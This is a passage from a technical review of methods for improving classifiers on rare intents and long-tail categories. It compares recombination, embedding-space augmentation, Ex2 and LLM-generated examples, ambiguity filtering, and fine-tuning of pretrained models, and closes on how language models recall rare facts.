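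Swapping one state name for another in a question relies on conditional independence, the assumption that the rest of the question means the same thing whichever state it names. Jia and Liang extended the method from names to whole phrases, so that "what is the highest mountain in ohio?" can become a question about the highest mountain in the states that border Texas. They note that the assumption fails when a phrase refers back to something earlier, as pronouns do.

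| Recombination rule | GeoQuery | ATIS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 76.3% |
| Swap names | 85.4% | 79.9% |
| Swap whole phrases | 87.5% | not tested |
| Best combination | 89.3% | 83.3% |

Coverage doesn't explain all of these gains. The best combination for ATIS swapped names and also strung three unrelated examples together, and the stringing adds no new ways of asking a question. Jia and Liang think the longer examples helped because they were harder. In a separate test on artificial data, new independent examples helped more than recombined ones. On a third benchmark, the average gain was only 1.7 points, perhaps because the limited range of possible queries made the task more like ordinary classification. If so, the gain for tire_pressure may also be small, since choosing an intent is ordinary classification.

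Andreas (2019), in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, proposed a more general rule that needs no list of names or grammar. If two fragments appear in the same surroundings somewhere in the data, each may replace the other anywhere else. Suppose the assistant has a common intent for checking a phone's battery. In "Check my battery level" and "Check my tire pressure", the fragments "battery level" and "tire pressure" both follow "Check my", so the rule can turn "Is my battery level too low?" into "Is my tire pressure too low?" and change the label to match. The rare intent gains a sentence structure that none of its own examples had. The rule can't add the word "under-inflated" unless some other intent uses it.

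A hand-written rule can work very well on artificial language. In one test, a network had to turn commands into sequences of actions, but the training data showed "jump" only on its own. The network got none of the longer commands with "jump" right. After Andreas added 395 synthetic examples to the original 12,620, it got 87% right, although only 5% of the test examples were among the synthetic ones. The rule could produce new uses of "jump" because "run", "walk" and "look" appeared both alone, as "jump" did, and in longer commands. Without those three single-word examples, it would have produced none.

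Results on natural questions were more mixed. On a version of GeoQuery whose test queries never appear in training, accuracy rose from 39% to 49%. When the test repeated training queries in new wording, accuracy stayed at 68%. On a dataset of questions about academic papers, the rule didn't help on either kind of test, which Andreas attributes to those queries rarely reusing smaller parts.

He also read 100 synthetic examples for GeoQuery and 100 for English Wikipedia. Of the GeoQuery examples, 98% matched their formal query. Only 51% of the Wikipedia sentences made sense, because the rule had no formal query to constrain it. Synthetic requests to a voice assistant probably fall somewhere between the two, so a developer should read a sample before training on them. According to *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022), some later methods use neural models to learn how to recombine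 examples, which makes them learned generators.

### Adding differences and noise to embeddings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence inside a model. Rules can alter these numbers directly, and the developer then trains only the final layer on the result. Adding random noise is the simplest such rule. The linear delta rule takes the difference between two examples of a class and adds it to a third:

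new = x_i − x_j + x_k

A new point can be made by adding the difference between two examples' vectors to the vector of a third. If the first example is a more polite version of the second, the new point should represent a more polite version of the third. When the three examples are independent, the new points have the same average as the class but three times its variance, whereas SMOTE's points have too little variance. A developer also can't read a vector to check whether it still represents a request about tires.

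Kumar, Glaude and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look At Feature Space Data Augmentation For Few-Shot Intent Classification*, tested these rules in almost exactly the tire_pressure situation. They reduced one of the seven SNIPS intents to ten utterances, kept all the data for the other six, and repeated this for each intent with ten random draws. Average accuracy over all the intents was 87.5% without augmentation. Adding 512 copied embeddings raised it to 95.7%, and adding 512 linear delta points raised it to 95.9%. With all the original data, accuracy was 98.1%.

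Copying therefore provided about 98% of the gain. This makes sense because the intent made up about a seventh of the test set but had only ten training examples, against about 11,200 for the other six intents, so its prior was about 5.2 logits too low. The 512 copies raise it by log(522/10), or 4.0 logits. Linear delta closed only 0.2 of the 2.5 points that remained between copying and the full data, which is well within the variation between draws. Kumar and colleagues consider it consistently better than copying because it also led slightly on a second dataset, but real utterances would clearly have helped much more.

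Another rule borrows variety from other classes. Wei (2021), in *Good-Enough Example Extrapolation*, moves each example of a source class s to a target class t by exchanging the class averages:

new = x_s − average(s) + average(t)

The rule shifts the play_music requests to the centre of the tire_pressure requests without changing how they are spread. It assumes that requests vary in the same way in both intents, which is plausible for politeness or length but not for the names of musicians. With ten target examples, the estimated centre is also off by about a third of the class's standard deviation in each dimension (1/√10), and this error is carried into every new point.

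Wei cut half the classes in three datasets to 20 or 50 examples each. The baseline copied examples until all classes were the same size. The table gives accuracy when the reduced classes had 20 examples each, for SNIPS, news headlines in 41 categories, and relations between named entities in 64 categories. The last column is the average of the other three.

| Rule | SNIPS | Headlines | Relations | Average |
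|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 88.9% | 27.3% | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Midpoint of two examples | 89.3% | 27.0% | 49.1% | 55.1% |
| Linear delta | 86.4% | 29.9% | 50.9% | 55.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 89.1% | 31.9% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| Borrowed variation | 90.6% | 32.7% | 56.3% | 59.9% |

Borrowed variation did best on all three datasets, but plain noise, which contains no information about language, achieved more than half of borrowed variation's gain over copying. The comparison is also slightly unfair to noise, because Wei's table uses five noisy versions per example, while a further experiment found that adding more kept helping until about 16. Wei concedes that the rule needs comparison with more baselines before he can recommend it.

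Kumar and colleagues had less success borrowing from other intents. They trained a network to extract differences from one intent and apply them to another, and with 100 new points it reached 91.3%, compared with 94.3% for copies. This may be because they first fine-tuned BERT on the intents, whereas Wei left it unchanged. Fine-tuning tends to pull the examples of each class together, which leaves less shared variation to borrow.

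Image researchers make similar assumptions, such as that variance is equal in frequent and rare classes, or that rare objects appear against the same backgrounds as common ones. *Geometric Prior Guided Feature Representation Learning for Long-Tailed Classification* (2024) objects that the evidence supports neither assumption. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) still includes methods of both kinds in its review of earlier work.

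### Do rare classes benefit from what common ones teach?

If the assistant learned from its common intents that "please" never matters, a developer wouldn't need a rule that adds "please" to requests about tires. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this kind of transfer on images of 49 handwritten Japanese characters. They changed every image at random, for example by making the strokes thicker or thinner, and left between 4,828 and five images per character. A network is invariant to such a change if its predictions stay the same. They measured this by the average of

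Σ P(y | x) × log[P(y | x) / P(y | x′)]

where the sum runs over the characters y, and x′ is a changed version of image x. Perfect invariance gives zero.

The networks were much less invariant to changes in rare characters than in common ones, even though the same kinds of changes applied to both. Balancing the classes late in training helped only a little, because it repeats the same few images without altering them in new ways. The gap remained when every character had the same number of original images and the common ones differed only in having more altered versions, so it came mainly from how many changes to each character the network was trained on.

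With random stroke thickness, average accuracy across the characters was 39.5%, with or without balancing. Using a hand-written rule to apply fresh random changes in thickness during training raised it to 53.6%. Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the changes in the data without using the rule, which raised accuracy to 49.2%. They could write an exact rule because they had created the variation themselves. Developers seldom know the source of variation in language so precisely, though lists of cities or tires come close.

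Known image symmetries also help on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, networks with late balancing reached 41.0% accuracy. The learned changes raised this to 42.7%, and RandAugment, a set of standard hand-written image edits, raised it to 45.5%. With a loss that enforces wider margins for rare classes, however, the learned changes scored a point higher than RandAugment.

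The same augmentation can help some classes and harm others. When Zhou and colleagues applied their learned changes to every class of CIFAR-100, rather than only those with fewer than 100 images, accuracy fell to 39.8%, below the result without them. On the ten-class version of CIFAR, small classes gained, while large ones, which already had enough real variety, could lose accuracy from the imperfect images. A rule that suits the common classes better can instead help them and harm the rare ones. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports that Balestriero and colleagues found uneven effects across ImageNet classes even for standard edits such as cropping and changing colours. For example, a colour change that is harmless in a picture of a car may make a lemon look like a lime.

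Word deletion should affect intents unevenly for a similar reason. Suppose a rule deletes each word with 10% probability. If "tire" is the only word that distinguishes a request from one about the weather, 10% of the edited versions lose it. If any of three words would reveal the intent, as in a request to play a song from an album, only 0.1% lose all three. The rule then adds far more mislabeled examples to tire_pressure than to play_music.

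With 150 intents, average recall can rise even if recall on tire_pressure falls sharply. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) instead measures how much augmentation widens the range of accuracy across classes. This would reveal the drop if tire_pressure became the worst intent, but not if another intent was already worse. A developer therefore also needs to compare recall on tire_pressure before and after adding the rule.

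## How does duplication compare with learned example generation on rare intents and relations?

A learned generator is a trained model that writes new examples of a category. Given ten requests about tire pressure, it might write "Are my tires under-inflated", a wording that duplication can't produce and a template is unlikely to. In 2021, Lee and colleagues built one called Ex2 (for "example extrapolation") and compared it with duplication at matched frequencies. More recent work mostly prompts a large language model instead. The prompted models tend to write utterances that are too alike, and some fit a neighbouring intent better than the intended one.

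### How Ex2 extends a category

Ex2 uses the frequent categories to learn how a handful of examples relates to the rest of a category:

1. Divide the training data into slices, such as one per intent, and set the rare ones aside.
2. Draw K + 1 examples from a frequent slice.
3. Train a language model to write one of them when given the other K.
4. After training on all the frequent slices, give the model K examples from a rare slice and let it write a new one.
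5. Label the new example with the rare category, and repeat until the slice is large enough.
6. Train the classifier on the real and new examples together.

In step 3, training maximizes log p(e* | e₁, …, e_K), where e* is the example the model has to write. For instance, the model might see three requests to play music and have to write a fourth. To do this well, it has to infer what the three have in common and what may vary, such as the song or how polite the request is. It never sees tire_pressure in training, so it has to apply the same skill to an unfamiliar intent.

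Lee and colleagues hide intent names from the generator and replace slot names, such as "location", with numbers. If the input began with the name "play_music", the generator could ignore the three requests it was given and produce typical music requests it had memorized, which would not help with a new intent. Both the generator and the classifier start from T5-XL, a large language model pretrained to turn one text into another.

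### Equal frequency, different examples

Ex2's generated examples add new wordings and also raise the prior of the rare slice, so comparing Ex2 only with no augmentation would mix the two effects. The upsampling baseline separates them by copying rare examples until each rare slice is as large as the median frequent slice, which is also the size Ex2 generates up to. The classifier therefore learns nearly the same prior in both cases, and the gap between their results measures the value of the new examples.

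The comparison covers three tasks. CLINC150 has 150 intents in ten domains, with 100 training utterances per intent. In each of ten runs, Lee and colleagues cut the 15 intents in one domain to ten utterances each. On SNIPS, which has seven intents, they cut one intent at a time to ten utterances.

The third task is relation extraction, in which a model reads a sentence with two marked phrases and names the relation between them, such as cause and effect. In FewRel, a common benchmark, the model chooses from a short list of candidate relations. Lee and colleagues made a harder version, FewRel-Open, in which the candidates include all the frequent relations as well as rare ones. A model that had beaten human accuracy on FewRel got only 50.4% of the rare relations right on FewRel-Open.

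The table gives results on the rare slices alone.

| Measure | No augmentation | Upsampling | Ex2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, accuracy | 93.7% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| CLINC150, macro F1 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 80.4 |
| SNIPS, intent accuracy | 74.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| SNIPS, slot F1 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| FewRel-Open, accuracy | 64.5% | 62.5% | 70.7% |

On SNIPS, Ex2 raises intent accuracy by 20 points, of which upsampling provides 6 and the new examples provide 14. Kumar and colleagues, who also cut SNIPS intents to ten utterances, had found that copying provided almost all of the gain from their augmentation rules, but those rules only rearranged the embeddings of the same ten utterances, whereas Ex2 adds wordings from elsewhere. Upsampling doesn't help with slots at all, presumably because copies contain no new place names or dates.

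On FewRel-Open, upsampling lowered the classifier's score by 2.0 points on rare relations and 1.5 points overall. On the rare relations, Ex2 scored 6.2 points higher than no augmentation and 8.2 points higher than upsampling. (The paper's text reports a 7.2-point gain, which matches neither comparison in its table.) Overfitting to the copied examples is a likely reason upsampling hurt. The training sentences came from Wikipedia, but the test also included news and biomedical text.

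The CLINC150 result is less impressive than it looks. Ex2 leads upsampling by 15.9 points of macro F1 but only 1.2 points of accuracy. The macro F1 figures are also too low to be averages over the 15 rare intents. The unaugmented classifier has an overall accuracy of 97.4%. Even if every one of its test errors had involved a rare intent, the average F1 of those intents would have been about 85, but its reported macro F1 is 60.6.

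A probable explanation is that common software for computing macro F1 counts any non-rare intent the model wrongly predicts as an extra category with an F1 of zero. The reported figures would fit if the model wrongly predicted about nine such intents without augmentation, eight with upsampling and three with Ex2. Accuracy is therefore the safer measure here. Of the 450 test requests for rare intents in each run, upsampling gets about three more right than no augmentation, and Ex2 gets about five more right than upsampling.

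Lee and colleagues didn't train a classifier with hand-written augmentation under the same conditions, so their results don't show how much better Ex2 is than templates, word edits or back-translation. They also didn't test logit adjustment or other copying rates. In the image experiments described earlier, copying rare examples until they matched the frequency of common classes was often not the best rate, so a tuned rate might have narrowed the gap between copying and Ex2. On FewRel-Open, training without augmentation is the stronger baseline because copying made results worse.

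### What the generator needs

With K = 1, the generator is given a single utterance and writes another from the same intent, which amounts to paraphrasing. On CLINC150, this did no better than the baselines. Two exemplars were enough to beat them, and more helped further, even though the exemplars came from the same set of rare utterances each time. One utterance isn't enough to tell which of its features are optional, such as the word "my" in the earlier example.

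This result doesn't show that back-translation is useless, because back-translation restates a request, while the K = 1 generator had to produce a different one from a single example.

The output also varies more when the exemplars do. When Lee and colleagues gave Ex2 five requests for help with languages, it generated three more about languages. When they replaced three of the five with requests about mathematics, physics and programming, its outputs included "can you teach me history". So if all ten tire_pressure utterances are about adding air, the generator may never produce one about a warning light.

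The generator also has to be large and pretrained. The next table shows accuracy on rare relations in the FewRel-Open validation data. Every row uses the same T5-XL classifier.

| Examples added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.7% |
| Copies | 62.5% |
| Ex2 with T5-XL | 69.2% |
| Ex2 with T5-Large | 63.5% |
| Ex2 with T5-Base | 55.3% |
| Ex2 with T5-XL, not pretrained | 46.2% |

Only the largest pretrained generator beat no augmentation. The two weakest also did worse than copying, which at least adds correct examples.

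Hiding the names of intents and slots helped less clearly. On SNIPS validation data, intent accuracy was 96.6% with all names hidden and 95.9% with all names shown, a difference of about five requests in 700. Slot F1 was lower with names hidden (76.7) than with names shown (79.4), probably because a name like "artist" helps the generator find suitable values. With a smaller generator, Lee and colleagues found that hiding names greatly improved intent accuracy.

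On SNIPS, the generator had too few categories to learn from. With one intent held out, only six remained, and the generator sometimes wrote requests typical of those six for the rare intent. For example, it wrote "play me something close by neylandville" as a request to book a restaurant. Even so, Ex2 had its largest accuracy gain on SNIPS. Some wrong labels may be acceptable when the alternative is to repeat ten utterances nearly 190 times each. The problem should be smaller for the voice assistant, which has 149 frequent intents. Lee and colleagues nonetheless advise against using Ex2 in a real product unless people check the generated examples.

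### Why prompted generators reach a ceiling

Developers now usually prompt a large language model instead of training a generator. They give it the name or definition of an intent, often with a few examples, and ask it to write more. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3 70B in 11 languages, on tasks that included intent recognition. The researchers put ten real examples in the prompt and trained smaller models on the output.

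With up to about 100 training examples, fine-tuning on generated data worked about as well as fine-tuning on human data. Beyond that, more human data continued to help, while the gains from generated data levelled off. With 400 examples, human data led by up to 10 points in languages with little or moderate text online and by up to 5 points in English and German. Pecher and colleagues attribute the gap to the generated examples being less varied and less informative, and note that they did not try to make them more varied.

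This pattern would appear if a generator could produce only some of the ways people phrase a request. Suppose drivers ask about tire pressure in 50 equally common ways, as in the earlier example, but a generator only ever produces 25 of them. The table shows how much of this variety the training examples cover on average.

| Training examples | Written by drivers | Written by the generator |
|---|---|---|
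| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 20 | 33% | 28% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 400 | 100% | 50% |

With ten examples, the two sources are almost equally good, so a small test wouldn't reveal the problem. A Good-Turing estimate from 100 generated utterances wouldn't reveal it either. It would put the missing mass at about 2%, even though about half of drivers' requests would still follow patterns absent from the training data. The estimate would be low because it covers only patterns the generator can produce.

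*Generating Diverse Training Samples for Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (Li, Dai and Li, 2025) reports a ceiling at about 32 generated examples per relation. Without special measures, the generator, a small Llama 2 model, repeated itself. When prompted for sentences about where people died, it generated the same sentence about a computer scientist in Beijing at steps 4 and 13.

To counter this, they told the model to make each sentence different from the earlier ones. They also fine-tuned it on other relations, much as Ex2 does, to prefer real examples over near-copies and mislabelled ones. Results mostly improved, but on one benchmark, requesting 32 sentences at once worked better without the fine-tuning (F1 of 36.0 versus 26.4).

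The next table shows a relation classifier's F1 score, pooled over all relations, with real examples, generated examples, and both.

| Dataset, examples per relation | Real only | Generated only | Real and generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-TACRED, 8 | 44.8 | 34.8 | 57.4 |
| Re-TACRED, 32 | 62.3 | 50.7 | 64.6 |
| SemEval, 8 | 61.4 | 42.0 | 67.9 |
| SemEval, 32 | 81.1 | 47.7 | 80.4 |

Generated sentences helped a lot when there were eight real sentences per relation, and little or not at all when there were 32. The last column somewhat overstates the benefit, because Li and colleagues added whichever number of generated sentences (8, 16 or 32) gave the best score. They made every relation equally scarce, so the gain can't come from a corrected prior. Some of it may come from longer training, because they didn't test adding copies of the real sentences instead.

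### Varied wording and varied style

Language models generally write less varied text than people do. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared human answers to a wide range of questions with answers from 12 models. On a 100-point scale where higher scores mean less overlap in wording between answers, human text scored 89 and model text 80. The models' vocabulary also grew more slowly as the amount of text increased. Models with over 400 billion parameters weren't significantly more varied than those with around 10 billion, so choosing a larger generator may not solve the problem.

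El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, asked a model for software requirements either one at a time or 20 at a time. When it generates 20, the requirements it has already written are in its context. Asking for 20 reduced repeated phrases by about a quarter and raised the F1 of classifiers trained on the output in all four tasks, by 6 to 44 points.

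Variety alone isn't enough, however. Automatically rewriting the prompt to make the output as varied as possible raised F1 by 32.5 and 1.9 points on two tasks but lowered it by 4.5 and 7.8 on the others. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, similarly found that more varied generated text helped with story completion and question answering only as long as it stayed close to the distribution of real text.

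For intents, variety of style seems to matter more than variety of topic. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) generated conversations from intent definitions, without any real examples. They varied the topic in some versions, such as the destination of a trip, and the user's style in others, such as polite questions, bare keywords or slang. They then trained two classifiers on each version. The table gives macro F1 on data from a commercial travel assistant and on SGD, a public collection of conversations.

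| What varied | Travel, Llama | Travel, DistilRoBERTa | SGD, Llama | SGD, DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | 0.706 | 0.652 | 0.727 | 0.760 |
| Topic | 0.743 | 0.624 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Topic and style | 0.735 | 0.685 | 0.736 | 0.752 |
| Style | 0.763 | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.781 |

Varying the style alone beat specifying nothing in all four columns, while varying only the topic lowered F1 for DistilRoBERTa.

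Another experiment by Abbasiantaeb and colleagues suggests a risk in adding generated examples only to rare intents. They first trained a classifier entirely on generated data, then replaced the generated data with human data for every intent except two. The average F1 of those two intents fell from 0.84 to 0.38. They attribute the drop to the classifier learning to treat the language model's style as a sign of those intents, a shortcut like the chest drains in the pneumothorax images.

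A developer who gives tire_pressure 90 generated utterances and leaves the other intents with only human ones creates much the same situation. The assistant could learn to associate tidy, complete sentences with tires, and then miss a driver who says "tires ok?". The ten real utterances offer some protection. Generating some utterances for the common intents should also help, because style would then no longer reveal the intent. Ex2 also adds examples only to rare slices, but it is trained on human utterances from the same dataset, so its style is probably closer to theirs.

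Abbasiantaeb and colleagues also report that generated data can be better than human data for rare intents. In the travel data, one intent makes up more than half the examples and four have fewer than 35 each. The Llama classifier's macro F1 was 0.788 with generated data and 0.728 with human data, but its accuracy was lower with generated data, at 76.5% compared with 84.3%. A shift in the prior towards rare intents would also raise macro F1 and lower accuracy, so copying the rare human examples might have worked as well. With DistilRoBERTa, human data gave the better macro F1.

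### Utterances that fit another intent better

A generator given only tire_pressure examples has no information about which neighbouring intents to avoid. Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026), in *How DDAIR you?*, measured how often generated utterances are ambiguous as a result. They averaged the embeddings of each intent's few real utterances, and counted a generated utterance as ambiguous if it lay closer to another intent's average than to its own. On two datasets with 77 and 150 narrow intents, fewer than 20% of the utterances from one generator, Mistral 7B, were ambiguous. On MPGT, a set of conversations with a hospital robot that has eight broad intents such as "inform" and "suggest", two of three embedding models flagged more than 40%.

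They tried dropping the ambiguous utterances, and also asking the generator to rewrite them after telling it which intent they resembled. For comparison, they applied an earlier filter from Lin, Papangelis and colleagues (2023), in *Selective In-Context Data Augmentation for Intent Detection using Pointwise V-Information*. The filter scores a generated utterance x with intended label y by

log₂ P(y | x) − log₂ P(y)

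The first probability comes from a classifier trained on the real utterances. The second comes from a classifier trained on the labels alone, which learns only how common each intent is. The score measures, in bits, how much evidence the utterance provides for the intent.

The table shows macro F1 for BERT trained on five real utterances per intent and up to ten from Llama 3 8B.

| Treatment of generated utterances | BANKING77 | CLINC150 | MPGT |
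|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 72.1 | 85.3 | 80.3 |
| Drop ambiguous ones | 70.4 | 84.1 | 83.0 |
| Rewrite ambiguous ones up to three times | 72.7 | 85.5 | 80.5 |
| Drop those that provide little evidence | 55.1 | 66.5 | 71.5 |

Rewriting made little difference on any of the datasets. Dropping ambiguous utterances helped only on MPGT, where the intents are broad and errors were common.

Lin and colleagues had much better results with their own filter. With ten real utterances per intent, adding all the generated ones lowered accuracy on BANKING77 from 86.1% to 84.2%, while adding only those that passed the filter raised it to 88.6%. They generated up to 128 utterances for every real one, so they could reject many and still have enough. They also set each intent's threshold using labelled validation utterances, which a developer with only ten examples per intent wouldn't have.

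In the 2026 comparison, by contrast, the same filter kept two of the ten generated utterances for some intents and nine for others. Castillo-López and colleagues blame the resulting class imbalance for the poor scores. But each intent also had five real utterances, so the totals were 7 and 14 examples, a difference of only 0.7 logits. The loss of useful examples probably did more harm.

Filters can also remove correct utterances. In the earlier example, the embedding test might discard the ambiguous "Is the pressure low?" because its embedding is closer to weather.

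The sentence raises the probability of tires from 1% to 17%, which gives it an evidence score of 4.1 bits. A completely clear request would score 6.6 bits, so a threshold set at the average would probably reject this one. If tire requests are common in use, the assistant needs examples like this to get ambiguous requests right.

Other developers ask a second language model whether each utterance fits its label. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for this, and it rejected 7% of the generated user turns for SGD and 9% for the travel data. In a separate comparison without style or topic instructions, this filtering raised macro F1 by 0.01 to 0.02. GPT-4.1's own macro F1 on real travel conversations was only 0.64, lower than that of the classifiers trained on the generated data, so it must have rejected some good examples and passed some bad ones.

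### Where the new information comes from

In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) point to the data-processing inequality, which implies that generated data can't contain more information than the generator's training data and inputs. The ten utterances don't contain the word "under-inflated", so it has to come from the generator's other training data, mostly from pretraining. This fits the result that Ex2 without pretraining was far worse than no augmentation.

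The classifier in that study had started from the same pretrained T5-XL as the generator and had seen the same frequent intents, so the reason it needed help is less obvious. It probably had most of the relevant knowledge but hadn't learned from ten examples to connect it with the rare label. The image networks discussed earlier similarly didn't fully apply what they had learned about variation in common classes to rare ones. Generated examples make the connection explicit. When the generator is much larger than the classifier, as in the experiments of Pecher and colleagues, it can also pass on knowledge that the classifier never had.

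A language model is a poor source of examples when its pretraining data contains little text like the requests in the slice. *Large Language Model Data Generation for Enhanced Intent Recognition in German Speech* (2025) compared generators for German voice commands. Training on data from LeoLM, a model built for German, gave better results on unseen data than training on data from ChatGPT or Llama 3. Using LeoLM's data alone also seemed to work better than combining data from all three.

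The generator may also produce all the right wordings but at the wrong rates, which distorts the classifier's logits in the same way as unevenly spread SMOTE points.

False statements in the generated examples matter less. Lee and colleagues argue that a sentence saying the sun sets in the north is still a good example of the relation between a thing and the direction in which it sets. But the generator can't learn from pretraining how a company separates its own intents, so it helps to include definitions of neighbouring intents and examples of each in the prompt. For instance, a developer may want "Should I pump my tires" to go to tire_pressure and "Where can I pump my tires" to go to navigation.

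Jiang and colleagues recommend having the model rewrite real examples so that the output keeps their variety, but ten utterances have little variety to keep. Once the assistant is in use, however, it receives real, unlabelled requests. Lee and colleagues mention that a large language model could label such inputs instead of writing new ones. If 2% of requests are about tires, a set of 5,000 would include about 100 tire requests in drivers' own words. A developer would only have to check the requests that the model labels as being about tires, plus a sample of the rest to see what it misses.

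## How much of the problem remains in large pretrained models?

A large pretrained model has already learned about tires, pumps and warning lights from other text. Ten utterances mainly have to link the relevant part of that knowledge to the label tire_pressure, so they no longer have to include every way of describing low pressure.

CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, shows how much this can help. It can classify a photograph without labelled examples by comparing it with a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a cat". In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, CLIP used this way correctly classified 67.7% of test images in the rarest categories of ImageNet-LT and 69.2% in the most frequent. The networks that Zhu and colleagues trained on that dataset reached only 28.2% on rare categories, even after prior correction.

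The rare categories of ImageNet-LT are mostly ordinary things that have few images in that dataset. On iNaturalist, whose 8,142 categories are species, CLIP recognized broad groups such as kingdoms well but was poor at naming the species. Pretraining therefore helps most with categories that are rare in the developer's data but common in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning or prompting can still give the model a poor prior.

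### How fine-tuning can harm rare categories

The same paper compared several ways of adapting CLIP. All the trained versions used the logit-adjusted loss, and their final layers started from CLIP's embeddings of the category names.

| What training changed | ImageNet-LT, frequent | ImageNet-LT, rare | Places-LT, frequent | Places-LT, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.2% | 67.7% | 38.3% | 45.9% |
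| Final layer only | 77.6% | 68.0% | 49.1% | 48.2% |
| All weights | 82.2% | 53.8% | 51.6% | 36.2% |
| A small, arbitrary set of weights | 80.9% | 72.2% | 51.3% | 51.1% |
| A small added module | 81.3% | 73.4% | 51.7% | 50.9% |

Fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights made it 14 points worse on the rare categories of ImageNet-LT than leaving it unchanged. Fine-tuning only about 0.1% to 2% of them improved results on both common and rare categories, even with an arbitrary choice of weights.

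The label counts can't explain the harm, because the loss already corrected for them. The paper blames a change in the class-conditional distributions. After full fine-tuning, the distances among a rare category's training images, measured in the model's features, no longer match the distances among its test images. Let ζ be the probability of an input within its category in training, divided by the same probability at test time. The training loss then depends on

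logit(y) + log P_train(y) + log ζ(y)

The logit-adjusted loss accounts for the second term but not the third. If ζ is 10 for a rare category, its logit ends up about 2.3 too low. A developer can't fix this from label counts, and estimating ζ would take more examples of the rare category.

This explanation is hard to tell apart from ordinary overfitting, which the paper also found on rare categories after full fine-tuning. Both would make the training images look more typical of their category than new images do, and updating fewer weights would reduce both.

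Fine-tuning without correcting for category frequency did much more damage. A new final layer trained with ordinary cross-entropy got 82.6% of frequent categories right but only 13.8% of rare ones. Light fine-tuning of the rest of the network raised accuracy on rare categories to 33.7%, and switching to the logit-adjusted loss raised it to 61.7%. Also starting the final layer from the category names brought it to 71.5%. The voice assistant could similarly start the vector for tire_pressure from the embedding of a short description of the intent, which takes little compute. All these experiments used images, though, so a developer would need to check whether light fine-tuning has the same advantage on utterances.

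### The prior of a prompted model

A developer can also skip fine-tuning, list the 150 intents in a prompt and ask a language model to choose. Because the model isn't trained on the 14,910 utterances, it can't learn from them that only 0.07% are about tires. Its interpretation of "Is the pressure low?" will still depend on its pretraining data, the names and descriptions of the intents, and any examples in the prompt, none of which necessarily reflects how often drivers ask about their tires.

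A developer can check for a skewed prior by running the prompt on a sample of recent requests and comparing the shares that the model and a person assign to tires. If the model assigns 0.5% and the person 2%, the model is missing most of these requests. A better description of the intent may fix that. If the developer has access to the model's probabilities, raising the intent's score may also work.

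Prompting a strong model doesn't guarantee good results on unusual intents. On the travel conversations described earlier, GPT-4.1 did worse than the best classifiers trained on generated data, though newer models may have narrowed the gap. You also have to explain in the prompt how the company separates its intents, as you do when generating examples.

### Facts that are rare in the pretraining text

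Rarity in the pretraining data is easiest to study with factual questions. Questions about one obscure person form a slice, and researchers can estimate how often the answer appeared in training. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions more accurately when more of their pretraining documents mentioned the relevant entity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) recounts that accuracy on rare facts also rose steadily with the logarithm of model size within the BLOOM model family.

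*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews how models lose such knowledge. Rare facts contribute little to the gradient and compete with common ones for space in the network, and compressing a model after training can erase them. Optimizers may also give rare tokens too little probability, as described earlier.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) marked every mention of each person, place or thing in Wikipedia and then trained models on it, which made it possible to count the passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. The one-billion-parameter model answered 66% of questions correctly when the two often appeared together, but only 7.4% across all of PopQA, a question set made up mostly of rare facts. Going from 170 million parameters to one billion helped with facts found in at least 100 passages and hardly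 at all with rarer ones. Rare facts may begin to benefit only at larger sizes, which would be consistent with the BLOOM result, since the largest BLOOM model is more than a hundred times bigger.

Frequency did not fully determine which facts the same model learned and retained. Over intervals of 20,000 training steps, it learned about 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times and forgot roughly 5% of those that appeared more than a thousand times.

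Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored each reference by how well its title, authors and other details matched a real publication. Average quality followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of weights, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation across 16 models of known size.

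In the middle of the range, a tenfold increase in S added about 0.08 to quality, and a tenfold increase in P added about 0.22 in three of the four model families. At these rates, a little over twice as many weights would make up for a topic being a tenth as common. This estimate is probably too optimistic for a single rare fact, because a topic with a million publications also has a million correct answers, and the models could give whichever ten they had memorized best.

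### Stored but not recalled

The largest models may have stored most rare facts but fail to produce them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Popular and rare facts differed by only a few points in encoding, but often by more than 25 points in recall.

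Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, and as known only if it passes all four. If a model passed each test independently with 95% probability for a popular fact and 85% for a rare one, it would encode almost 100% of popular facts and 98% of rare ones, but know only 81% and 52%.

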